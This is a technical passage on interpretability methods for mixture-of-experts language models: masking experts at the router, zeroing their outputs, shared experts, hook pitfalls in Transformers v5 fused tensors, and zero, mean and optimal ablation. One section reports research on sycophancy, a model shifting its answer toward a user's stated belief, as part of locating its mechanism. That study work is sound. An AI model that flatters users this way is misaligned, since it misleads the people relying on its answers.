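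*How to Loop MoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring every masked set to leave at least k experts unmasked in each layer. The method sets the masked experts' probabilities to zero before selection and renormalises the rest. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) states the same condition for a mask that sets scores slightly below the layer's minimum. Without that small margin, a masked expert could tie with the lowest-scoring eligible one if exactly k experts remain. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a tiny random number for edge cases, which would leave the outcome of such a tie to chance.

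A mask value that works inside a top-k routine can be unsafe in an ablation. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) describes a routine that picks experts one at a time and marks each pick with −1. It uses −1 rather than 0 because, with 256 experts, most softmax probabilities are so close to zero that a 0 might not distinguish the experts already picked. If an ablation set the probabilities of experts 1, 2 and 3 to −1 and the code read its weights from the edited list, it would select expert 4, with 0.032, and one masked expert, with −1. Renormalising would give expert 4 a weight of −0.033 and the masked expert a weight of 1.033, so the masked expert would supply nearly all of the output.

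### Masking the experts behind an answer

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tests whether a few experts are necessary for recalling a fact by excluding them. Models often answer a question correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others, so for each question the method looks for experts that the router weights more heavily in the languages where the answer is right.

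The paper averages each expert's weight over all the tokens of the question and answer, then subtracts the expert's usual weight in that language. An expert qualifies if a rank test finds higher values for the correct languages (p ≤ 0.05) and the difference between the medians exceeds a threshold. The paper leaves out the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the language itself, and blacklists experts that rank among the most heavily weighted for many questions. It keeps at most 25 experts per question.

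The test then masks all the experts found for a question, by setting their scores to the layer's minimum, and asks the question again in every language. It covers two models, each of which has 128 routed experts per layer and selects 8 for each token:

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Average number masked per question | 20.4 | 16.7 |
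| Correct answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost with experts found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost with a random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Masking about 20 of some 6,000 experts loses about 43% of the correct answers, pooled over both models. Masking experts found for a different question is a more informative baseline than masking a random set, because it tests whether the method simply finds experts that the model needs for factual questions in general. This baseline loses only two or three percentage points more than the random one, so most of the effect seems specific to the question.

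However, neither baseline controls for how much the masked experts were used. With 8 of 128 experts active, an average expert processes one token in 16, so a random set may hardly run during a short question and answer. The method selects experts that had more weight than usual on this question in the languages that produced the right answer. Some of the gap between 48% and 5% could therefore arise because the method's mask reroutes more of the computation. A stricter test would compare the selected experts with experts that had equal weight on the question, but no more in the languages where the answer was right than in those where it was wrong.

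*How to Loop MoE* controls for how often the router selects the masked experts. In small models that run the same layers several times, it masks the least-used experts, which together receive about 10% of the router's selections, and compares the effect with that of masking 20 random groups of other experts, each with about the same share. For one model with 64 experts in the repeated layers, masking the 9 least-used raises the loss by 0.141 nats, compared with an average of 0.087 for the random groups. Across 16 combinations of model and training length, masking the least-used group never does less damage than masking every one of the random groups. An expert that the router seldom selects can evidently still be hard to replace.

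The answers that stay correct after masking in Bandarkar and colleagues' test are difficult to interpret. The masked experts may not have contributed to them, or the substitute experts may have compensated. The paper favours the second explanation for at least some cases, noting that masking turns 3% to 4% of wrong answers into right ones, more than the 1% to 2% expected from running the model again. If rerouting can correct a wrong answer, it can presumably also preserve a right one. The share of correct answers lost would then underestimate how many of the experts mattered.

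That argument is plausible, though the gains are almost as common with random sets. The gains show that changing the routing can help, but not that the experts identified for a particular question have good substitutes. Bandarkar and colleagues also find that masking works markedly less well if the model answers correctly in over 80% of languages. They suggest that such knowledge is more robust, which would fit with the model having several routes to it.

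Even if the model loses an answer when experts are masked, that doesn't establish that those experts store the fact. They might perform some other step in retrieving it, as the paper acknowledges, or the higher weight on the remaining experts might disrupt a later step. In the paper, raising the identified experts' scores instead, to encourage the router to use them in every language, didn't improve performance. The explanation it gives is that raising the scores may not supply information that earlier layers failed to produce.

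### Does a very negative score flatten the weights?

Bandarkar and colleagues chose the layer's minimum instead of a very negative number because, they claim in their appendix, setting a score to something like −1,000,000 "causes softmax to flatten the difference in weights between the top-k experts". If that were true, many exclusion experiments would be suspect, because masks with large negative scores are common.

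For an ordinary softmax, the claim is wrong. The masked expert's score enters only through the denominator D, which is the sum of all the exponentials. For two surviving experts i and j, D cancels:

w_i / w_j = (e^(z_i) / D) / (e^(z_j) / D) = e^(z_i − z_j)

Renormalisation preserves this ratio. In the example, expert 2's weight is e ≈ 2.72 times expert 3's, whether the masked score is 0, −10 or −1,000,000. The appendix says that Qwen3-30B-A3B's gating function takes a softmax over all the experts and then renormalises the top k, so the claim doesn't hold for the model the paper applies it to.

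Yoon and colleagues write the same weights as a softmax over the selected experts only, which shows that the other experts' scores have no influence. Some models select experts before applying the softmax. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, first picks four experts and then applies a softmax to their scores, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026). For unmasked experts, the two orders give identical weights.

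Without renormalisation, the value of the masked score scales all the other weights by the same factor. In the earlier table, the two weights are 0.665 and 0.245 with minus infinity, and 0.610 and 0.225 with the layer's minimum. Minus infinity therefore slightly widens the absolute gap between them, which is the opposite of flattening. In a layer with 128 experts, the lowest probability is usually tiny, so the two masks should give almost the same result.

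The appendix says that GLM-4.5-Air is exempt because its sigmoid treats each score separately. This is true, but a renormalised softmax also preserves the ratios between the remaining experts' weights. As long as enough eligible experts remain, both of the paper's models should produce the same outputs with either mask, apart from rounding, so the paper's results don't depend on the mistake.

The claim would hold if a router standardised its scores before the softmax, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the four-expert example, a score of −1,000,000 would make the standard deviation about 433,000. Dividing by it would shrink the gap between experts 2 and 3 to almost nothing, and each would get a weight of 0.5. Neither model standardises its scores, according to the formulas in the appendix.

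Excluding an expert can also make the weights more even, whatever number the mask uses. If the scores are 3, 1, 0.9 and 0, experts 1 and 2 start with weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Once expert 1 is excluded, experts 2 and 3 get 0.525 and 0.475. These weights are more even because expert 1 scored far above expert 2, while experts 2 and 3 had similar scores. Someone who inspected the weights only after applying a very negative mask might well mistake this for an effect of the mask's size.

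Masking an expert with a very negative score can distort later calculations that use the scores. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* includes a soft intervention that raises or lowers an expert's score by a multiple of the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer, because routers differ in the range of scores they produce. If a script masked one of 128 experts with −1,000,000 and then calculated the standard deviation, it would get about 88,000. Raising another expert's score by half of that would give that expert practically all the weight. Calculating the standard deviation before masking avoids this.

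A moderate penalty may not exclude the expert at all. Subtracting 1.5 from expert 1's score in the original example gives scores of 1.5, 2, 1 and 0. The router still selects experts 1 and 2, now with weights of 0.378 and 0.622, so the mask only reduces expert 1's share. On a token where the original scores were closer together, the same penalty would replace expert 1 with another expert. A single experiment would then mix two interventions, reducing an expert's weight on some tokens and replacing the expert on others.

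### Masking 40% of the experts at different depths

Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, apply exclusion on a much larger scale. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer has 256 routed experts and selects 8 for each token. In the chosen layers, they rank the experts by the size (L2 norm) of their weights and mask the smallest 40%, or 102 per layer. The mask sets their scores to a large negative value before selection, so the router chooses from the other 154.

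The model then translates 100 short programs from one programming language to another. A translation counts as retained if it has valid syntax and its similarity to the unmasked model's translation is at least 0.85 after the code is put in a standard format. If both translations are invalid, an exact match also counts.

| Masked layers | Number of layers | Translations retained (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
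| Early (0–9) | 10 | 64 |
| Middle (10–29) | 20 | 67 |
| Late (30–39) | 10 | 80 |
| All | 40 | 55 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers are fragile and late layers tolerate masking. The early and late regions have the same number of layers, and the contrast between them is reasonably large for 100 prompts. The middle region has twice as many layers, so its mask covers about 2,040 experts instead of 1,020. The model still retained 67 translations under that mask, which may mean that each middle layer tolerates masking better than each early layer, although the difference of three between the early and middle scores is too small to mean much by itself.

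A larger run with 300 prompts supports the result for late layers. Masking 40% of the experts in those layers retains 249 translations (83%). Masking 30% of the experts in every layer retains only 150 (50%), but that mask covers about three times as many experts.

The score measures resemblance to the original output, so a correct translation written differently can count as a failure. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the 20 failures from late-layer masking by hand and found many of them acceptable. The figure of 80 therefore probably underestimates how many translations remain usable. The same may be true of the other regions, so it is hard to say how the correction would affect the comparison.

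### Replaceable or unimportant?

These figures measure how well other experts can replace the masked ones, so they don't show that the late layers contribute least. Under the mask, every token still gets eight routed experts per layer, and any shared expert keeps running. The figure of 80 means that, for most prompts, the substitutes in the late layers produced a similar enough translation. The masked experts could have been adding a lot to the residual stream if other experts could add something similar.

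The routing measurements in the same study make this plausible. Around layer 20, the top-ranked expert's probability is about 0.024 higher than the second's. By layer 37, the difference is about 0.006, and the probabilities are nearly uniform over the 256 experts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the late experts may be functionally similar, so tokens can move to other experts with little disruption. In that case, the late layers would score well even if the model relied heavily on them.

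Masks can also look harmless if the masked experts processed few tokens. The experts with the smallest weights aren't necessarily the least used, so masking the same percentage of experts in each region may not reroute the same number of tokens. Late layers also have fewer layers after them in which a small change could grow. A higher score for the late layers could therefore reflect good substitute experts, little rerouting or less room for damage to spread, and the scores alone don't distinguish these explanations.

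Yoon and colleagues show that how replaceable experts are also depends on the token. At the last mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they compare the router's choice with 32 alternative sets of eight experts, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. The choice among these sets matters little on 79% of the tokens in correct solutions to maths problems, where the alternatives give the next token an average probability above 90%. On these tokens, the router's own choice gives 99.6% and the best of the 33 sets gives 99.8%.

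On another 7% of tokens, the alternatives average 0.5 or less. Here the router's choice gives 40.2% and the best set gives 60.6%. Taking the best of 33 favors the alternatives, but the router's choice is best on only 0.8% of these tokens, whereas a random pick among the 33 would be best on about 3%. So the choice of experts matters a good deal on a small share of tokens, and the router isn't especially good at making it.

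An exclusion experiment that averages over all tokens would mostly count those on which substitution does no harm. The masked experts would then look replaceable even if they were necessary at the few points where a solution can go wrong. Scoring whole answers, as Bandarkar and colleagues do, is more sensitive to those points. Yoon and colleagues' figures may also explain why masking sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

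Excluding an expert doesn't measure its contribution, but it is the right test for Sharma and colleagues because they want to prune the model. Once an engineer has deleted an expert, the router has to choose from those that remain. How much the deleted expert used to contribute doesn't matter if the others can make up for it. Zeroing the expert's contribution would test the effect of a gap that the pruned model doesn't have.

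Excluding an expert at the router can reproduce the pruned model exactly. Deleting expert 1 and its row of the router matrix leaves scores of 2, 1 and 0. Setting expert 1's score to minus infinity before the softmax gives the same weights, whether or not the layer renormalises. Setting its probability to zero after the softmax is equivalent to pruning only if the layer renormalises. Without renormalisation, experts 2 and 3 get weights of 0.237 and 0.087, while the pruned model would give them 0.665 and 0.245.

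Pruning decisions still require testing all the candidate experts together, because experts, like attention heads, can compensate for one another when only one is missing. Sharma and colleagues guard against this by masking their candidates together. They also tested three of their best masks on 500 new prompts. The most successful one masks half the experts in the last five layers, or 640 of the model's 10,240, and retains 419 translations.

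Exclusion also makes sense when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. *Routes of Reasoning* changes the router scores of experts associated with types of reasoning, such as planning or checking earlier work, to stop models from reasoning longer than necessary. Across four models and four benchmarks, this reduces generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never falls by more than half a percentage point. The same intervention on equal-sized random sets of experts makes the output longer in 14 of 16 cases.

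The random sets are good evidence that the choice of suppressed experts matters. They don't show that suppressing "planning" experts shortens the output by removing planning, because the experts that replace them might end the reasoning sooner. *Routes of Reasoning* notes that an expert's association with a behaviour doesn't establish what the expert causally controls. A claim that planning is localised in these experts would need to rule out this alternative, though someone who only wants shorter answers can ignore it.

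## Zeroing expert outputs when shared experts remain

When a mask zeroes an expert's output after the router has chosen its experts, no other expert replaces it, so the layer's sum loses that expert's term. In the four-expert example, where experts 1 and 2 have weights of 0.731 and 0.269, zeroing expert 1's output leaves 0.269 E_2(x), which is what expert 2 contributed before.

Some masks then rescale the surviving weights to sum to one. This can also happen by accident, if a researcher zeroes expert 1's weight before the line of code that renormalises. The layer now returns 1.0 E_2(x), so the mask has changed its output by

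−0.731 E_1(x) + 0.731 E_2(x)

Besides removing expert 1, this mask makes expert 2's contribution 3.7 times as large. With the earlier outputs of 4 for expert 1 and 2 for expert 2, the layer returns 2, whereas only subtracting expert 1's contribution would leave 0.54. If expert 2 had also returned 4, the rescaled output would have equalled the original, and expert 1 would have appeared to have no effect.

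Removing an expert with weight g and rescaling the other weights to sum to one again multiplies each of them by 1 / (1 − g), just as blocking a token does in attention. With eight equally weighted experts per token, the factor is only 1.14. The distortion is worst for experts with unusually high weights, which a localisation study is especially likely to single out.

Rescaling to one is riskier in a model that doesn't normally renormalise its routing weights. Qwen1.5-MoE seems to be such a model, since Hugging Face's documented default configuration for its architecture turns renormalisation off. Suppose a token's four experts have weights of 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05. Zeroing the first and rescaling the rest to sum to one would multiply the other three weights by five, while restoring the original total of 0.30 would multiply them by 1.5.

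The case for rescaling is that zeroing an expert makes the layer's output smaller than later layers usually receive. Bandarkar and colleagues exclude experts at the router partly for this reason. Mean ablation addresses the same concern without changing the other experts' contributions. The layer keeps expert 1's weight of 0.731 but multiplies it by that expert's average output. The average should cover only tokens that the router sends to expert 1. LLM Compressor, a library for shrinking models, has a calibration mode that sends every token to every expert, so an average collected in that mode would include many tokens that expert 1 doesn't normally process.

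### What "all experts off" leaves

Zeroing every routed expert removes the whole feed-forward computation in some models and only part of it in others. All 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts layers without a shared expert, so only attention remains. GLM-4.5-Air has one dense layer with an ordinary feed-forward network, followed by 45 mixture-of-experts layers that each have a shared expert. The dense network and the 45 shared experts still run when all 5,760 routed experts are zeroed.

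In Hugging Face's documented default configuration for the GLM architecture, whose layer and expert counts match GLM-4.5-Air, each expert has 1,408 internal neurons. A token passes through eight routed experts and one shared expert, so a ninth of the active neurons in each mixture-of-experts layer remain active when the routed experts are masked. The mask also leaves the dense layer intact, which has 10,944 neurons, nearly as many as the nine experts together.

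| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 48 of 48 | 45 of 46 | 24 of 24 |
| Routed experts per token | 8 of 128 | 8 of 128 | 4 of 60 |
| Shared neurons per such layer | 0 | 1,408 | 5,632 |
| Active neurons left with every routed expert zeroed | None | One ninth | Half |

The same mask would therefore test three different things. If Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped producing sensible text and Qwen1.5-MoE still produced some, the difference could simply come from the half of Qwen1.5-MoE's feed-forward layer that the mask left active.

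Neuron counts are only a rough guide to what remains. If a layer adds the shared output at full weight while the eight routed experts split a total weight of one, the shared expert may contribute far more than a ninth of the output. Comparing the lengths of the shared and routed vectors on the test prompts gives a better estimate.

Qwen1.5-MoE's announcement describes four shared experts, but its code contains a single module, a mismatch that a user raises on Hugging Face's forum in *Why is there only one shared expert in the code?*. The module probably combines all four, since its intermediate size of 5,632 is four times the 1,408 of a routed expert. Four feed-forward networks whose outputs the layer adds are mathematically the same as one network with all their neurons side by side. Zeroing the module's output therefore removes all four at once. A researcher could zero a quarter of its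 neurons instead, but that quarter may not correspond to a meaningful unit.

### What a hook on the whole block catches

In Transformers, a mixture-of-experts block is one module that contains the router and the experts. In the version 5 code for Qwen3 from Hugging Face (2025), the block's calculation comes down to two lines:

```
_, weights, index = self.gate(x)          # the router
return self.experts(x, index, weights)    # weighted sum over experts
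```

This block has no shared expert, so a forward hook on it receives only the routed output. In LLM Compressor's code for GLM, the block has three parts named experts, gate and shared_experts. A hook on the GLM block receives the combined routed and shared output, while a hook on the experts module receives only the routed part. If the routed experts return 3.46 in some channel and the shared expert returns 1.5, zeroing the block leaves 0 and zeroing the experts module leaves 1.5. A script that zeroes "the MoE block" in both models therefore also removes GLM's shared expert, even though the script contains no reference to shared experts.

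The block's return value has changed too. An older version of the Qwen3 code, which VeOmni's *Qwen3 MoE training guide* reproduces, returns a pair: the layer's output and the router's scores. (VeOmni is a framework for training models.) A hook written for that version might contain

```
output[0][...] = 0
```

With the older code, this line selects the layer's output from the pair and zeroes it. The newer block returns a single tensor whose first dimension indexes the prompts in the batch, so the same line zeroes the output for only the first prompt. The hook still works when prompts are run one at a time, but in a batch of 16 it ablates just one of them. The average effect then shrinks to roughly a sixteenth of its true size, which makes the experts look less important than they are, and the code raises no error.

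A hook that zeroes everything the older block returns wipes the router's scores as well as the output. Losing the scores doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it ruins any later analysis of which experts the router chose. In the newer code, the library records the scores at the router itself, so masking the experts' outputs leaves that layer's record unchanged, and the log still lists a zeroed expert among those selected.

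### A search for experts that found none

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, looked for the components behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to match a belief the user has stated. They give the model each multiple-choice question in two versions, one with the user's opinion and one without it, and measure

belief push = (score of agreeing answer − score of other answer, with the opinion) − (the same difference, without it)

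The scores are logits. If the agreeing answer leads by 2 with the opinion and by 0.5 without it, the belief push is 1.5.

To find which components produce this shift, the paper swaps activations between the two versions, which avoids the unnatural inputs that zeroing can create. Copying a component's activation from the neutral version into the run with the opinion tests whether the component is necessary for the shift, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. The paper also checks that the component's activations distinguish the two versions and compares the component with a control of the same type.

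| Components selected | OLMoE | Granite | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Mixture-of-experts blocks | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Individual experts | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The paper calls its Qwen model only "Qwen1.5-MoE" and cites Qwen's 2024 release, so the model is presumably Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. The paper doesn't specify whether this is the base or chat version, which matters for sycophancy because chat training can change how a model responds to users' opinions.

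Hassani and colleagues attribute the zero to Qwen's shared experts, which "cannot appear in a routed contrast". Such a contrast measures how much more the router favours an expert when the user states a belief. A shared expert processes every token in both versions, so its difference is always zero, even if its output changes. For example, it could add 1 towards the agreeing answer without the stated belief and 3 with it, and the contrast would not detect the increase of 2.

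That explains why the shared expert is missing from the list, but not why the list is empty, since Qwen1.5-MoE also has 24 × 60 = 1,440 routed experts that could have appeared on it. These may contribute little to sycophancy, or many of them may contribute a little each. The search may also have missed some of them for a reason similar to the shared expert's, because a routed expert that runs equally often in both versions can still produce a different output when the opinion is present. If the search relied on differences in routing, it would have missed such experts in OLMoE and Granite too, and the counts of five and six there may be too low.

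One mixture-of-experts block in Qwen passed the swap tests, which is a good reason not to read "none found" as "experts play no part". The block's output includes the outputs of both routed and shared experts. Something in it apparently carries part of the shift, but swapping the whole block can't separate the routed experts' contribution from that of the shared experts.

The paper's editing results are weaker evidence on this point. Its conditional subtraction removes the part of a component's output that lies along a "belief direction", the average difference between activations with and without the opinion. This eliminates 87% of the belief push in Qwen, 77% in OLMoE and 60% in Granite. Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts the router selects. But they try the edit on nine combinations of component types, three of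 which contain only attention components, so the 87% shows that an edit can suppress the behaviour without a list of experts, not that the shared expert produces it.

Routing also has some effect in Qwen. A baseline that steers the router away from belief-related experts removes 23% of the push. It also lowers the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, to 83% of the original, so some of the 23% could be a side effect of general damage.

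The existing search would have returned zero for the shared expert whether or not it was responsible for the push. A more direct test would take the Qwen block that passed and swap only the shared expert's output between the two versions, then only the sum of the routed outputs. If the shared swap removed most of the push and the routed swap removed little, that would be evidence that the shared expert was responsible.

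Bandarkar and colleagues' search for factual knowledge has the same limitation in GLM-4.5-Air because it can never select the shared expert, which keeps running while the mask is active. Some of the answers that their masks left intact may have depended on that expert.

### Experts stored in one tensor

In older versions of Transformers, each Qwen3 expert was a separate module, so a researcher could zero the output of expert 17, for example, with a forward hook. Version 5 has no separate expert modules. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes how the library stacks the experts' weights into a single three-dimensional tensor when it loads a model. This stacking lets the GPU run many experts at once.

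For Qwen3, VeOmni's *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading* lists two such tensors per layer. With E experts, I internal neurons per expert and a residual stream of width H, their shapes are

gate_up_proj: E × 2I × H

down_proj: E × H × I

An expert's number is now just its position along the first dimension. The downloaded files still list each expert separately, under names such as `experts.0.down_proj.weight`, so anyone who takes module names from them will look for modules that the loaded model doesn't have. Code that looks up expert 17 by name should fail with an error, but a script that attaches hooks to every module whose name matches a pattern may find no matches and continue, leaving another mask that never runs.

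Granite, like Qwen3, uses fused storage. *add moe support*, from the language model library vLLM, shows that Granite's code has its own class for keeping the experts together. vLLM's code distinguishes the two layouts by checking whether the experts are a list of modules or three-dimensional parameters, and a researcher can make the same check before writing a mask.

A hook on the fused experts module is too late to isolate one expert. The module returns one vector per token, in which the weighted outputs of all the selected experts are already added together. Cutting that vector into slices would repeat the mistake of zeroing a "head" after W_O. But the module's inputs still keep the experts apart. The router passes it two small tables with one row per token and one column per selected expert, listing the experts' numbers and their weights. A pre-hook can set the weight to zero wherever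 the number matches:

```
def pre_hook(module, args):
    x, index, weights = args
    weights = weights.masked_fill(index == 17, 0)
    return x, index, weights
```

If the router sends a token to experts 17 and 40 with weights of 0.731 and 0.269, the pre-hook changes the weights to 0 and 0.269. The router has already done any renormalising, so this subtracts expert 17's direct contribution. Setting every weight to zero removes all the routed experts but leaves the shared expert running, if the block has one. To rescale the remaining weights, the code would have to divide them by their sum, which would give 0 / 0 for a token whose selected experts are all masked.

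Hugging Face uses the same operation when it spreads experts over several processors. *Fix wrong gradients for all non-expert parameters in expert-parallel training* describes a hook on the router that zeroes the scores of every expert a given processor doesn't hold. The commit also corrects the backward pass, where gradients for the rest of the model had omitted the contribution from experts on other processors. Importance scores based on those gradients could have been wrong even though the model's predictions were right.

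Masking the weights also makes it easier to choose token positions. In the older code, an expert module received only the tokens the router sent it, as rows of a two-dimensional table. A hook that used `output[:, -1] = 0` to zero the last token would have zeroed the last channel of the expert's output for every token it processed instead. The tables of numbers and weights have a row for every token, so the mask can select positions directly, as long as the code accounts for how the block lays the texts of a batch end to end.

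Another option is to zero the expert's slice of `down_proj`. If the experts have no biases, this also removes the expert's direct contribution, but at every position and until someone restores the weights. If expert 17 has an output bias, that bias stays in the sum, multiplied by the expert's routing weight. Zeroing the routing weight removes the bias as well.

### Switching to eager doesn't bring the modules back

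According to Hugging Face's *Experts backends*, Transformers can run the fused experts with a slower "eager" version that loops over the selected experts or with faster versions that process them together. The eager version still has no separate module to hook for each expert, because the loop reads slices of the same fused tensor. Switching to eager therefore doesn't help here, although eager attention was required for `head_mask` to work.

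All versions of the expert code combine the experts' outputs using the routing weights, so a mask on those weights applies whichever version runs. If a researcher instead writes the mask into one version's code, it stops applying when the model switches to another. On a graphics processor, a model set to use "grouped_mm" automatically switches to "batched_mm" when it starts generating new tokens. A mask added only to grouped_mm would therefore suppress the expert while the model processed the prompt, but not while it generated the answer.

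For experiments that need separate modules, *Defuser* converts some fused blocks in Transformers 5.3 and later back into individual layers for each expert, so that ordinary hooks work again. The conversion should not change the model's calculations, and comparing logits before and after it, with nothing masked, can confirm this up to rounding.

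## Effects that spread after a correct mask

A mask that deletes exactly the intended vector can still produce a misleading score, because the score comes from the end of the model, after every later layer has responded to the change. Those layers may receive values that did not occur in training. Normalisation rescales what remains in the residual stream, and later heads and feed-forward layers compute different outputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, later routers may also pick different experts.

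### What each replacement removes

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output on an input x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference dataset, and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces a(x) with μ, so it removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces a(x) with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input, which removes δ(x) but adds the other input's deviation.

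Suppose a head adds 2, 4, 6 and 8 to some channel on four prompts, and a later neuron returns the amount by which that channel exceeds 4.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Neuron's output on the four prompts | Average output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Resample | One of the four at random | Random | 1.5 | 5.5 |
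| Best constant | 5.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

All of these replacements make the neuron's output independent of the prompt, so they delete the same information, but their errors range from 2.75 to 5.5. Zero does badly because it lies outside the head's usual range and turns off the neuron on every prompt. Resampling inserts only values within that range but does even worse here, because the value often comes from a very different prompt.

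Zero can also act as a signal in its own right. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study neurons that carry a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They pair each prompt x with a partner x' that differs only in the fact asserted, so one of the two is true and the other false. They then place any replacement value v on a scale:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a(x') − a(x))

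The midpoint m is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. Setting λ to +1 gives the original activation, 0 gives the midpoint, where the neuron pushes the output toward neither verdict, and −1 gives the activation on the partner prompt.

Take a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m is 4. Zeroing it on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2. The mask inserts a verdict of "false" twice as strong as the one on a real false statement, rather than removing the neuron's verdict. On the false statement, zeroing gives λ = +2, which doubles the correct verdict. A researcher who averaged over both kinds of statement would mix two opposite interventions.

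### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference dataset, and it matches what happens when an engineer deletes a head. It therefore suits the question Park and colleagues ask, which is how a reasoning model performs when a group of heads is completely off. They don't claim that zero is the right value for measuring a head's mechanism, and they accept that mean ablation is often better in controlled settings.

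They object that open-ended maths offers no good reference dataset. When every prompt follows the same template, a researcher can average a head's output at the position of, say, the second name. In long solutions, the 500th token might belong to an equation in one and to a check of earlier work in another, so averaging by position mixes unrelated steps.

They also report a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). They mean-ablated two sets of five heads, one from the model's reasoning circuit and one from the circuit of the base model, before reasoning training. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the effects of the two sets barely differed.

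Larger differences between groups aren't a very good reason to prefer zero ablation. Both groups may matter about equally when their average outputs are left in place, in which case mean ablation gave the right answer. The larger differences could come from the groups' average outputs, or from how badly zeroing each group disturbs later layers.

The zero-ablation results on the same model don't clearly show that the reasoning heads matter more than the base-model heads, either. On AMC, zeroing the reasoning heads lowers the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the base-model heads lowers it further, to 53.0. The order reverses on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, where the score falls from 26.6 to 16.6 without the reasoning heads and to 23.3 without the base-model heads. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 6.7-point gap between the two ablations amounts to two problems.

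Park and colleagues zeroed heads from the circuit for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and the 1.5B model then scored 0.00 on all four benchmarks. Random guessing would score about 25 on one of these, GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Mean ablation of the same heads would help show whether the loss came from removing the information they carry or from removing their average output.

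### Optimal ablation

If zero and the mean are both somewhat arbitrary, one solution is to search for the least harmful value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component's output with the constant a* that minimises the ablated model's average loss. The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from those of the unaltered model. In the table above, a* is 5.5.

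Li and Janson's argument depends on separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and it is the only kind they want to measure. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which might make later layers process the input as if it were a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants. A mixture's loss is the average of its constants' losses, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best constant, a*. Any damage beyond what a* causes must therefore come from spoofing, since a* contains no more information about the input than the alternatives do.

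Li and Janson compare the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablate attention heads and feed-forward layers one at a time and measure the increase in loss.

| Method | Optimal loss increase as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
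|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives about nine times the optimal loss increase and mean ablation about three times. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Mean ablation's ranking is much closer to the counterfactual one than zero ablation's is, so mean ablation is better for identifying the most important components than the threefold figure suggests.

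Zero and mean ablation "overstate" importance only if we accept the optimal figure as the true one. That figure is the lowest by construction, and it can be too low. The search for a* uses prompts from the task under study, so the constant can carry a lot of information about the task even though it has none about the particular input. If a head adds the same helpful signal on every prompt, such as "a name comes next", a* can include that signal and the head will look unimportant.

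Optimal ablation also doesn't stop later components from compensating. The search picks the constant that works best after the rest of the model has responded, so any compensation lowers the score further.

### When the choice changes the result

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that the choice between zero and mean made little difference. They looked for the heads that matter most for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They zeroed random subsets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's share of the damage. They then ablated the top five heads both ways:

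| Ablation of the top five mathematics heads | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 points | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 points | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

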